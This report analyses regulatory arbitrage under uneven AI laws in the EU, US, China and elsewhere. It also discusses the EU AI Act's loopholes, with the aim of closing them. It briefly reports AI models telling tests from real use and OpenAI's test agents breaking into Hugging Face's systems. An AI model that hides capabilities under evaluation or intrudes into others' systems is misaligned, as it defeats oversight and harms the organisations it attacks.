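# Regulatory arbitrage and uneven safety standards as advanced AI spreads

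## AI spreading at different speeds under different rules

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that it falls under a lighter rule while the activity itself, and its risk, stay much the same. Companies have long done this with taxes, banking and shipping. Advanced AI gives them fresh room for it, because countries, states and institutions are taking up the technology at different speeds and writing different laws for it. The outcome is a patchwork, meaning a set of differing rules that apply at the same time to the same technology in different jurisdictions. (A jurisdiction is any country, state or bloc with the power to make and enforce rules.)

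Much of the new law concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, such as the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, uses the term general-purpose AI model for a model that can serve many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The same model can write code for a bank in Frankfurt and answer patients' questions in Lagos, under different laws in each city.

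### Gradual and sudden transitions

How much trouble a patchwork of rules causes depends partly on how fast AI arrives. In a gradual transition, AI enters economies over years or decades. Hospitals, banks and ministries buy it for one task at a time, and lawmakers can watch what goes wrong. In a sudden transition, capabilities jump within months, and AI takes over large parts of important work before most governments have finished their first law on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, treats several courses up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off if data or energy run short, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

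A gradual transition gives lawmakers time to learn. The EU scheduled different parts of its AI Act to start applying in different years, and it has already used experience with the early parts to revise the later ones. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected.

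Rules can also converge, given time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes for frontier models and finds four measures in all of them: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. CSIS attributes the overlap to the same researchers, companies and campaigners working on several of the texts between late 2023 and 2025, and doubts that the EU simply exported its approach. That kind of convergence needs a couple of years in which drafters can keep up with the technology.

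When rules are phased in gradually, they differ for a long time, sometimes even inside one jurisdiction. The EU has postponed its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. A system already on the market when its date arrives will fall under those duties only if its design later changes significantly. Makers and users of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. In 2029, two employers could therefore screen job applicants with nearly identical software, with only one version subject to the full rules because the other was sold before the deadline.

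Another reason gradual change does not by itself produce common rules is that governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Governments resolve this dilemma at different times and with different tolerance for risk. Companies that have paid to comply with one set of rules then have some reason to defend it.

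A fast transition would strain harmonisation far more. The EU's July amendments illustrate the ordinary pace. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the Parliament and Council adopted them about eight months later, even though the 27 countries already shared a parliament and a court and a major change was a postponement. Rival powers with no common legislature would need longer to agree on anything demanding. Meanwhile, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete had grown in a year from those taking a human programmer under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour.

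A single government can move much faster than several that must agree. On 12 June 2026, according to CSIS, the US government issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two frontier models from the US developer Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the controls about three weeks later, according to a July opinion piece in Observer. Governments would therefore probably still act during a sudden transition, but the speed would favour decisions that one government can take alone. Such decisions can widen the differences between countries overnight.

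A shock might instead bring governments together, and there is a little evidence for this. Mythos prompted the White House to study a compulsory review of models before release, though the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised reporting that the EU had renewed its push for a global agreement after a year of serious incidents. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, conceded that it would take time. These few cases suggest that alarm leads to national measures within weeks and international talks within months.

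The two kinds of transition can also happen together. A handful of laboratories may advance very quickly while most of the world's hospitals, courts and small businesses adopt AI slowly. Institutions that have barely begun to use AI would then face attacks, fraud or faulty products from systems several generations ahead of anything they have tested.

### Use, rules and enforcement

Places differ in who uses advanced AI, what the rules require, and whether anyone can enforce them. These factors do not vary together, so any one of them is a poor predictor of the others.

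The most visible differences are in how much AI is used. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Within a country, a large bank may run dozens of AI systems while a rural clinic runs none. Where use is low, people can miss the benefits, and the local regulator may never have had a reason to hire someone who understands the technology.

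AI rules differ in what they require and, perhaps even more, in whom they cover. Lawmakers often define a frontier model by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations. California's law starts at ten times that and also depends on the developer's revenue. Using the research group Epoch AI's training compute estimates for notable models, CSIS counted three models above the California threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more between the two thresholds. These counts are rough because developers seldom publish the numbers. Definitions of harm also differ. The EU's list of serious incidents includes violations of fundamental rights, while the US state laws that CSIS examined define catastrophe by thresholds of around 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

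Enforcement is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because a statute reads the same whether or not anyone enforces it. An authority needs legal power to demand documents and test a system, people who can interpret the results, and enough money to keep those people. The capacity gap is the difference between jurisdictions or institutions in the staff, tools and authority they have to check AI systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were stronger in setting up institutions than in evaluating systems or verifying compliance.

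Advances in AI are making safety testing harder. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected before release. A regulator that relies on a standard checklist could approve a system that a better-equipped regulator would block.

### Developers, deployers and harm across borders

A developer is an organisation that builds a model or system, close to what the AI Act calls a "provider". A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or bank, that uses an AI system in its own work. The distinction matters because the two are often in different countries and usually have different knowledge. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows the patients or customers and sees the mistakes.

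When an AI system is developed, hosted and used in different places, a fault can go uncorrected for a long time even if each authority does its job properly. In a hypothetical case, a developer in California trains a model, a cloud company runs it on servers in Singapore, and a hospital in Ghana uses it to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first. Over several months, the system ranks children with a certain infection too low. Ghana's health authorities can question the hospital, but the hospital has no access to the training data or the developer's test results. Authorities in Singapore have power over the data centre, where nothing has gone wrong. California's frontier law concerns catastrophes, and harm to a few dozen wrongly ranked patients might never reach its threshold. If the developer also sells the model in the EU, the European Commission can demand documents from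 it, but the Commission's task is to protect the EU's own market and residents.

AI can cause harm across borders without being sold abroad. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has since warned that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, as Uuk reports. Victims of such attacks depend most on the law that bound the developer beforehand, which may be that of a country where they cannot vote.

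### The main regimes in December 2026

The table lists the binding rules that matter most for developers and deployers of advanced AI. It leaves out general laws on privacy, product safety, discrimination and fraud, which apply to AI nearly everywhere.

| Jurisdiction | What binds | On whom | Since when | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: bans on certain practices, duties for general-purpose models, transparency duties; high-risk duties still to come | Providers that offer models or systems in the EU, wherever they are based; deployers in the EU | First bans 2 Feb 2025; model duties 2 Aug 2025, with enforcement from 2 Aug 2026; transparency 2 Aug 2026; ban on AI for non-consensual intimate imagery and child abuse material 2 Dec 2026 | Models: up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Banned practices: up to €35 million or 7% |
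| US, federal | No general AI statute; export controls and other executive orders case by case | Companies that a particular order covers | No general date; the directive on Mythos and Fable came on 12 June 2026 | Export-control penalties; none under the voluntary testing scheme |
| US, states | Safety frameworks and incident reports: California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act | Mainly large developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | California 1 Jan 2026; New York from 1 Jan 2027 | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
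| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI services and labels; Cybersecurity Law | Mainly companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China | 2022 to 2023 for the core rules; labels Sept 2025; amended Cybersecurity Law 1 Jan 2026 | Orders to correct, suspension of a service, fines under other statutes |
| UK | No AI statute; existing law, sector by sector | Companies under each regulator | No AI-specific date | Whatever each regulator's own law provides |
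| South Korea | AI Basic Act: notice and labelling, duties for "high-impact" uses, safety duties for the largest models | AI businesses, including foreign ones that serve Korean users | 22 Jan 2026 | Up to 30 million won; the government promised a grace period of at least a year |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act: a general duty to cooperate with government policy | Businesses that develop or use AI | In full since Sept 2025 | None |

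California's S.B. 53 has applied since January 2026. CSIS gives its start date as January 2027, which is the start date of New York's act.

Penalties vary even more than duties. South Korea's maximum fine is about $20,000, while a 3% fine under the EU AI Act would be €1.2 billion for a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion. A developer that weighs the expected cost of a breach would treat these as different kinds of obligation, even where the two laws require similar paperwork.

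The UK relies on existing authorities to regulate AI, such as the Financial Conduct Authority for finance and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data. Observer's July piece argues that companies may mind the lack of clarity in such a system more than they mind strictness, because strict rules are easier to plan around than undefined boundaries between regulators or a sudden US export order. The piece offers no data for this opinion. If it is right, rules that are lighter on paper will not always attract business.

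### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these enforcement powers among the furthest-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. They apply to every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* points out, so they cover OpenAI and Anthropic as well as France's Mistral.

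The EU requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller ones that the Commission singles out, must also evaluate the model, protect it against theft and intrusion, assess and reduce its "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. According to EUbusiness, models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so until then an older model can lawfully meet lower standards than a newer one from the same company.

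The AI Office, the European Commission's specialist body for the Act, prefers to start enforcement by discussing a company's safety practices with the company. The Commission calls these discussions technical compliance dialogues in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If they are not enough, the Office can demand information and then access to the model for its own evaluation. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

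The Office first used these powers in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.) The Office sent one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

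These steps are all on the lower part of the ladder. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to take the higher steps if necessary. They also saw a weakness in how the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and said the EU needs its own means of checking claims about compute or test results.

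The July amendments partly address this. They strengthen the AI Office's powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Inspectors depend on national authorities and, where necessary, local police, so the power to inspect is of little use when a laboratory is outside the EU, for example in San Francisco. In those cases the Commission must rely on documents, access to the model and the threat of closing the large EU market to the company.

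National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A well-staffed authority can therefore be enforcing the law in one member state while a new, small one enforces the same law in another.

### China's rules on generative AI

China has no single AI act, but its rules bound generative AI providers before the EU's did. Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku) describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries regulate in small steps, issuing a narrow rule for each new problem. The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed in January 2023 by rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered media. The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, issued jointly by seven government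 departments, took effect that August.

China's Interim Measures make the provider of a public generative AI service responsible for what it generates. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. Since September 2025, providers must also add two labels to synthetic content, one that people can notice and an implicit one that helps trace the content. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, brought AI into a national statute for the first time. In December 2025, the authorities issued draft measures on AI companions and other human-like services, which would set strict requirements on emotional manipulation, the protection of minors and users' consent to the use of their interaction data.

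Sun finds that enforcement in China has become markedly stronger. National campaigns now cover the misuse of AI, and local regulators have acted against services that companies launched without filing them. The EU ties its heaviest duties to the model and what it might do, whereas the core Chinese rules apply to the service and mainly concern what it shows the public.

China's Interim Measures on generative AI do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company that builds a model only for customers abroad is therefore exempt, and the protection those customers get depends on the law where they live.

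## What counts as regulatory arbitrage

A Chinese developer whose customers have always been abroad is exempt from the Interim Measures without having arranged to be, so its exemption is not regulatory arbitrage. According to *White shoes in gray areas* (Murray 2025), a history of the concept, writers on financial regulation adopted the term in the 1980s to describe the clever ways firms reduced their regulatory burdens. Its use has broadened greatly since the financial crisis of 2007–08. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) finds little agreement on what the term covers and warns that applying it to all legal avoidance encourages the belief that all regulation is futile.

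### Fleischer's definition and a narrower one

The US law professor Victor Fleischer set out to give the first comprehensive theory of the practice in his article "Regulatory Arbitrage". Its abstract, in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes parties who restructure a transaction to reduce their regulatory costs while keeping its "underlying economics" largely the same. They take advantage of what the article calls "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment" (quoted in Pollman (2019), *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*). Fleischer's example is a company that would run best if it incorporated in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax, which changes its legal treatment but not its business.

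Regulatory arbitrage therefore requires a difference in legal treatment, a deliberate arrangement to benefit from it, and an activity that stays much the same. For AI, that means little change in what the system does, whom it affects and how dangerous it is. A developer that removes a dangerous capability so that its model falls under a lighter rule is not engaging in arbitrage, because it has changed the activity itself in the way the rules were meant to encourage.

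Writers on AI policy often use the term more narrowly. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala describes developers who find safety audits in one jurisdiction too burdensome and move development to another with fewer restrictions. That definition misses companies that stay where they are and change their legal category. Pollman covers both, using a distinction from Riles's *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (2016) between jurisdictional arbitrage, which uses differences between the laws of two places, and categorical arbitrage, which uses differences in how the law treats two similar things, often within one place.

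Even jurisdictional arbitrage may not involve a physical move. Before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that its US headquarters, where privacy law was weaker, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users its Irish office had served. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives an example of categorical arbitrage from farming. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed crops that had similar qualities but did not count as "genetically modified".

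*The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) shows that regulatory arbitrage, unlike financial arbitrage, does not close the gap it exploits. Traders who buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive push the two prices together, and their opportunity disappears. In the paper's example of regulatory arbitrage, a bank bears $1 in regulatory costs for holding a $100 share but only 50 cents for an equivalent derivative. That difference remains however much anyone trades, until the regulator changes one of the charges. Likewise, when companies exploit a gap between two AI laws, this does not by itself close the gap.

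### Evasion, avoision and other responses to a law

Evasion breaks the law, for example when a developer underreports its training compute to stay below a threshold. Avoision obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues also require that the conduct make economic sense compared with compliance.

Much regulatory arbitrage is also avoision, but not all of it is. Suppose a country regulates laboratories on its territory only to protect the people who live near them. A laboratory that leaves because of the law engages in arbitrage but does not defeat the law's purpose, since its former neighbours are now safe from it. If the law were meant to protect everyone who might use the laboratory's models, the same move would be avoision.

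The line between regulatory arbitrage and evasion is not always clear. Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique". Partnoy objects that a company that invents a new structure usually has no ruling on how the law will treat it, so it is betting on what a regulator or court will later decide. He would call such conduct "alegal" (neither legal nor illegal) at best and illegal at worst. His objection has some force for AI laws, many of which are too new for courts to have interpreted.

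Companies also choose locations for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as skilled staff or electricity. In arbitrage, as Riles puts it in a passage quoted by Pollman, "all relevant differences are differences of law or regulatory practice". In practice, the test is whether the company would have made the same choice if both places had had the same rules.

Leaving a market also differs from arbitrage, because the company gives up the activity there along with the duties. Lobbying differs too, because it aims to change the rule rather than work around it. Lobbying and arbitrage can be hard to tell apart when a company uses the possibility of moving as an argument. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, and told a British consultation on copyright that companies make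 strategic decisions about where to train models. Such statements are lobbying whether or not any company moves, and they are weak evidence that one will.

### The company's decision

Fleischer considered this kind of planning rational as long as the regulatory savings exceed the added transaction costs. For an AI company, it helps to split those costs up. The company moves if

S > M + L + (p × F) + T

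where S is the saving on compliance, M the cost of moving, L the profit on lost sales, p × F the expected penalty (the probability of a fine multiplied by its size) and T the cost of lost trust. All of them must cover the same period.

An invented example shows why it matters whom the law binds. A company earns 20 million a year in a strict country, before compliance costs. Compliance costs 4 million a year under the strict rules and 1 million under a neighbouring country's lax rules, and meeting the strict rules also satisfies the lax ones. The table shows the company's yearly profit from the strict market, in millions, after compliance costs but before any moving costs.

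| The company's choice | Law binds only firms established in the strict country | Law binds everyone who sells there |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and sell | 16 | 16 |
| Move and go on selling | 19 | 16 |
| Move and stop selling | −1 | −1 |

Moving saves the company 3 million a year if the law binds only firms established in the country, but nothing if it binds every firm that sells there, because the company would still owe the same 4 million. It could escape the strict rules by no longer selling there, but it would then lose 20 million to save 3 million. That would make sense only if its profit there were below 3 million, so small or poor countries have much less power over a developer than large, rich ones.

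The remaining costs can change the result even where the law binds only local firms. If moving has a one-time cost of 6 million, the company recovers it in two years. A 5% chance each year that a court rejects the new structure and the company is fined 30 million adds an average cost of 1.5 million a year, which doubles the recovery time to four years. If the company loses 15% of its profit in the strict market because customers disapprove of the move, the whole saving is gone.

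Real values for these terms are hard to find. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. They think these costs and the Act's heavy fines give companies a reason to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of it as they can. The figures are forecasts, however, and €400,000 would hardly affect a large laboratory's decisions.

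The cost of moving to another jurisdiction depends on what a company moves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes companies that relocate their business from those that only send computing work to a jurisdiction with lower standards. Sending a training run to a foreign data centre can be fairly cheap, since the researchers stay at home, but moving a headquarters means giving up many advantages at once. Pollman uses this to explain why technology companies cluster in places as expensive as San Francisco and New York, where they find skilled workers, investors and a legal system they otherwise value.

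Expected penalties can be far too low to deter misconduct. One study of US law against foreign bribery, which Partnoy cites, found that sanctions would have to rise about 22-fold to make the bribery unprofitable. Bribery is outright evasion, but low expected penalties also help companies whose schemes are only of doubtful legality, because regulators miss much of what companies do and have the resources to bring few cases.

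Loss of trust is the hardest consequence to predict. Transport for London refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, partly because Uber had used software elsewhere to keep officials from investigating it. Uber won the licence back the next year after accepting new oversight. Pollman reads this as a warning to companies that push regulatory arbitrage too hard, although Uber had several other scandals at the time. She adds that the public can react only to conduct it can see, and that companies selling to consumers probably have more to lose than those selling to businesses. A laboratory that quietly trains a model abroad for corporate clients would therefore have little reason to fear losing public trust.

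The inequality also assumes that a company acts as a single rational decision-maker. Partnoy points out that the people who design these schemes may profit personally even when the firm does not, while others refuse lucrative schemes because they find them wrong. Some companies will therefore move when it is unprofitable or stay when moving would be profitable.

### Four hard cases

A laboratory might train its models abroad because electricity is cheaper there. If it would have moved even under equal safety rules, this is an ordinary choice of location, even if the foreign rules are lighter. The case is harder when neither reason is enough alone. Suppose the move costs 2.5 million, cheaper electricity saves 2 million and lighter rules save 1 million, so the move is worthwhile only with both savings. Under the counterfactual test, this is arbitrage because the laboratory would have stayed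 home if the rules were equal, yet the company can truthfully name electricity as its main reason. Outsiders rarely see the figures needed to tell these cases apart. Some laws apply wherever the training takes place. The EU's duties for general-purpose models, for example, depend on where a company offers the model, so training elsewhere does not remove them.

Whether a developer engages in regulatory arbitrage by keeping a model for its own use depends on where the risk comes from. Suppose a law's safety duties begin when a developer sells a model. Keeping the model inside the company removes most of the danger that outsiders will misuse it, which is a real change if the law is meant to address that danger. But it does little to stop thieves from stealing the model, or to stop the model from causing damage while working for its developer. OpenAI's agents, for example, were still being tested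 when they broke into Hugging Face in July. A developer that withholds a model from sale to avoid safety duties, but uses it internally at full strength, is engaging in arbitrage with respect to these remaining dangers. People who disagree about such a case often disagree about which danger the law was meant to address. They may also disagree about whether the law applies at all. The EU AI Act, for instance, covers some systems that nobody sells, including those whose output people use in the EU.

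Open-weight models are even harder to classify. A developer that releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone download and run it. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from some duties because lawmakers wanted to encourage research and innovation. A developer that publishes its model and accepts the loss of control is using the exemption as lawmakers intended. That is not arbitrage in any useful sense, even if the developer's motive was the lighter duties. It becomes arbitrage if the developer meets the formal conditions but withholds what others would need to study or build on the model. The remaining dispute is about risk. A developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so an open release can be more dangerous than a closed one under stricter rules. A release that adds danger in this way fits poorly with Fleischer's condition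 that the substance of the activity stays the same, but it is a stronger reason for concern than ordinary arbitrage.

Skipping a market does not normally count as regulatory arbitrage, because the company loses the sales and residents lose the product along with its risks. It does count if the company withdraws on paper while a seemingly independent reseller supplies the same customers, because the activity then continues under a lighter rule. Staying away for a few months to pressure the government is closer to lobbying. The disputed case is a developer that actually stops selling in a country but builds systems elsewhere that can still harm that country's residents, for example through cyberattacks. Calling this arbitrage stretches the word, since the developer keeps none of the benefits of that market, but residents still lose whatever protection the law gave them by regulating sellers.

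### When arbitrage does harm

For Partnoy, the answer depends on the rule the company avoids. Getting around a rule can benefit society if the rule costs more than it is worth, but it does damage if the rule makes companies pay for harm they would otherwise leave to others. In the invented example, the strict rules cost the company an extra 3 million a year. The move makes society 7 million worse off if those rules prevent 10 million in harm to other people, but 2 million better off if they prevent only 1 million. The company makes the same choice in both cases because the harm to others does not appear in its inequality.

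A company's departure is therefore evidence of how burdensome a rule is, but not of what the rule achieves. That evidence can still be useful. Pollman recounts that Amazon shifted drone research from the United States to Canada and Britain while US rules made testing slow and difficult. In 2018, after the National Academies of Sciences had criticised the regulator for holding back progress, Congress ordered it to take a more permissive approach that weighed the risks. The independent experts' criticism suggests that the rules were bad. The move alone would not, because a company could equally have left to avoid a sensible precaution.

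Some legal scholars expect choice between legal systems to improve the law over time. O'Hara and Ribstein, quoted in Beylin (2020), suggest that inefficient regimes will end up governing fewer and fewer people and transactions. Such choice works best where the people choosing also bear the consequences. In 2008 traders at a London subsidiary of the US insurer AIG brought the whole group close to collapse. US taxpayers had no say in where the trading took place, but Riles writes that the traders' conduct, though largely beyond the reach of US regulators, left taxpayers responsible for $182 billion.

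Different rules are not in themselves a defect. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, concludes this about financial instruments that tax law treats as debt and banking rules treat as equity. *Regulatory Arbitrage and Hedge Fund Regulation* (2017) notes that hedge funds received special exemptions because they were private and had a high tolerance for risk. Similar reasoning could support a lighter rule for an AI system that only experts use, but this would become a problem if a company used the lighter rule for a system that reached the general public.

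Arbitrage around a bad rule also does harm. Fleischer argued that arbitrage shifts regulatory burdens onto those less able to avoid them and makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. A large developer can pay lawyers to find a way around a wasteful requirement, while a small competitor still pays to comply. The large developer then has less reason to press for repeal.

People will often have to judge a case of AI regulatory arbitrage before they know whether the rule being avoided was a good one. Compliance costs appear in company accounts within a year, but a rule against a rare catastrophe may have no visible benefit for decades, even if it is well worth having. A company that leaves the jurisdiction can therefore calculate what the rule costs, while the regulator has no comparable figure for the harm it prevents.

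## How companies can bring AI systems under lighter rules

The wording of a law largely determines whether a company can cut its compliance costs without changing its business much. Yew and colleagues searched the EU AI Act for wording that a company could exploit, and sorted the possible moves by how much of the law the company would escape. It can try to leave the Act's scope altogether, fit its work into an exemption, or accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with fewer duties.

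Most of these moves are hypothetical. When Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025, there was little documented avoision of the Act, so they argued mainly from precedents in other fields, such as car emissions, data protection and whaling. They accepted that court rulings could make some of these moves implausible.

### Leaving the Act's scope

Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act defines an AI system as machine-based, designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and able to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A company could try to escape this definition by having a person approve the software's outputs before they take effect. Suppose a lender's model rates every loan application and an employee clicks to confirm each rating. The lender might argue that the software only gives advice and has no autonomy.

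Yew and colleagues call such an employee a human "veneer". They point to a precedent in US medical software, whose makers can sometimes avoid device regulation by having a professional review the output. People tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, so the employee may pass on the model's errors and remove little of the risk.

The lender's argument is weaker than it looks because Article 3(1) lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system. Under guidelines the Commission issued in February 2025, a system is also autonomous enough if it generates its output by itself from inputs a person enters. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they make this argument hard to sustain for a lender whose employee only clicks "confirm".

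Companies can also hide an AI system behind conventional software. Under Recital 12, the Act's definition of an AI system excludes simpler traditional software and systems that only carry out rules written by people. A company could have a model process the raw data, pass the results to a rule-based program that makes the final decision, and describe the whole product as rule-based. Yew and colleagues call this "reverse AI-washing", because companies more often market ordinary software as AI. The model's mistakes would still carry over into the rule-based program.

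Yew and colleagues want EU lawmakers to close both openings by stating, in an amendment or in technical specifications, that systems with added human or software layers remain within scope. The main changes of July 2026 concerned deadlines, prohibited practices and the AI Office's powers, so this question is still largely left to guidelines and courts.

A company can also try to keep its system outside the Act's territorial scope. Under Article 2(1), the Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market, deployers in the EU, and companies elsewhere if people use their system's output in the EU. A company might therefore run its model abroad and give the output to an employee there, who makes a decision about someone in France. It would argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. Software could also replace the employee. In an example from Yew and colleagues, models outside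 the EU label a video's speech, images and sound, a rule-based program merges the labels into a single tag, and only the tag reaches EU users.

According to Recital 22, the Act covers foreign companies whose output is "intended to be used in the Union" in order to prevent circumvention. A court would therefore have good grounds to disregard an intermediary that only relays a model's output, although recitals guide interpretation and don't create legal duties.

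Companies have long used servers abroad as a legal defence, but it does not always work. When Google was sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law, it argued that the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because state residents had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois. Server location should matter even less under the AI Act, given the scope of Article 2(1).

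Copyright is a partial exception. Article 53(1)(c) requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether that law covers training outside the EU. The drafters tried to include such training through recital 106. If courts decide that a recital cannot extend copyright law that far, a developer could train a model abroad on works it could not freely copy in the EU and still sell the model in the EU.

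### Using the research and open-source exemptions

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a company could label product development as research, publish little of it, and hire away the specialists that smaller competitors need. Yew and colleagues compare this tactic to Japan's use of a scientific exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

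The exemption covers systems whose sole purpose is research, so the ordinary duties apply once a company sells its system to customers. It is more useful for parts of a system that are hard to trace. In many AI companies the same team does research and builds products, and large organisations often lose track of where a dataset came from. A manager who suspects that unregulated research data is ending up in a product has little reason to check. Yew and colleagues propose technical standards that would tie the exemptions to their original purposes by adding conditions.

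For open-source work there are two separate exemptions:

- Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or fall under the transparency duties of Article 50.
- Article 53(2) frees providers of open general-purpose models from some documentation duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and models with systemic risk get no relief at all.

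Neither exemption therefore offers much to a developer of the most powerful models. A developer of a smaller model could publish the weights but withhold documentation, restrict the licence, or leave out the safety tools that other companies would need to use the model lawfully in Europe. This practice is known as open-washing. Yew and colleagues wanted standards to specify what a developer must release and on what terms. The Commission settled part of this in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires very large users to get separate permission. A model can still meet the formal conditions even if hardly anyone can afford to run it.

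### Aiming for a lighter category

A company that cannot escape the Act may still influence which of its duties apply. Car makers have long used this tactic. In an example from Yew and colleagues, Chrysler designed a small 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under US environmental rules, so it had to meet less demanding standards than a passenger car.

Under the AI Act, a system's category depends partly on how the company describes it. Annex III lists education among the high-risk uses, and a high-risk system carries heavier duties than even the riskiest general-purpose model. A developer with a tutoring product therefore has a reason to present it as a general-purpose model that is also useful in schools. Yew and colleagues think this may already be happening, since some developers describe their technology as general-purpose while also offering it for education. Developers don't yet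 benefit from avoiding the high-risk duties, because the EU has postponed them. The AI Office's new powers over such products also make this relabeling easier to detect.

#### Compute thresholds and testing

A developer can honestly stay below the 10²⁵-operation threshold in Article 51(2) by building a small model. It can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model may be nearly as capable on many tasks, although its own training took far less compute. A developer can also spread training over many separate machines, which makes the total compute harder to measure and may give the developer an excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold.

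Even if no company tries to evade it, a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in two years and no longer exceed the EU's threshold, though it would be just as capable. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a set of commentaries from the Institute for Law & AI, expects California's higher threshold of 10²⁶ to have the same problem soon. It recommends that developers of frontier models report incidents involving any of their foundation models, regardless of training compute.

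The EU's compute threshold is harder to get around than a fixed number alone would be. The Commission can also designate capable smaller models, and recital 111 counts the compute spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data, so the total may include some of the otherwise hidden compute behind a distilled model. Yew and colleagues call for standards on how to count compute when training is decentralised.

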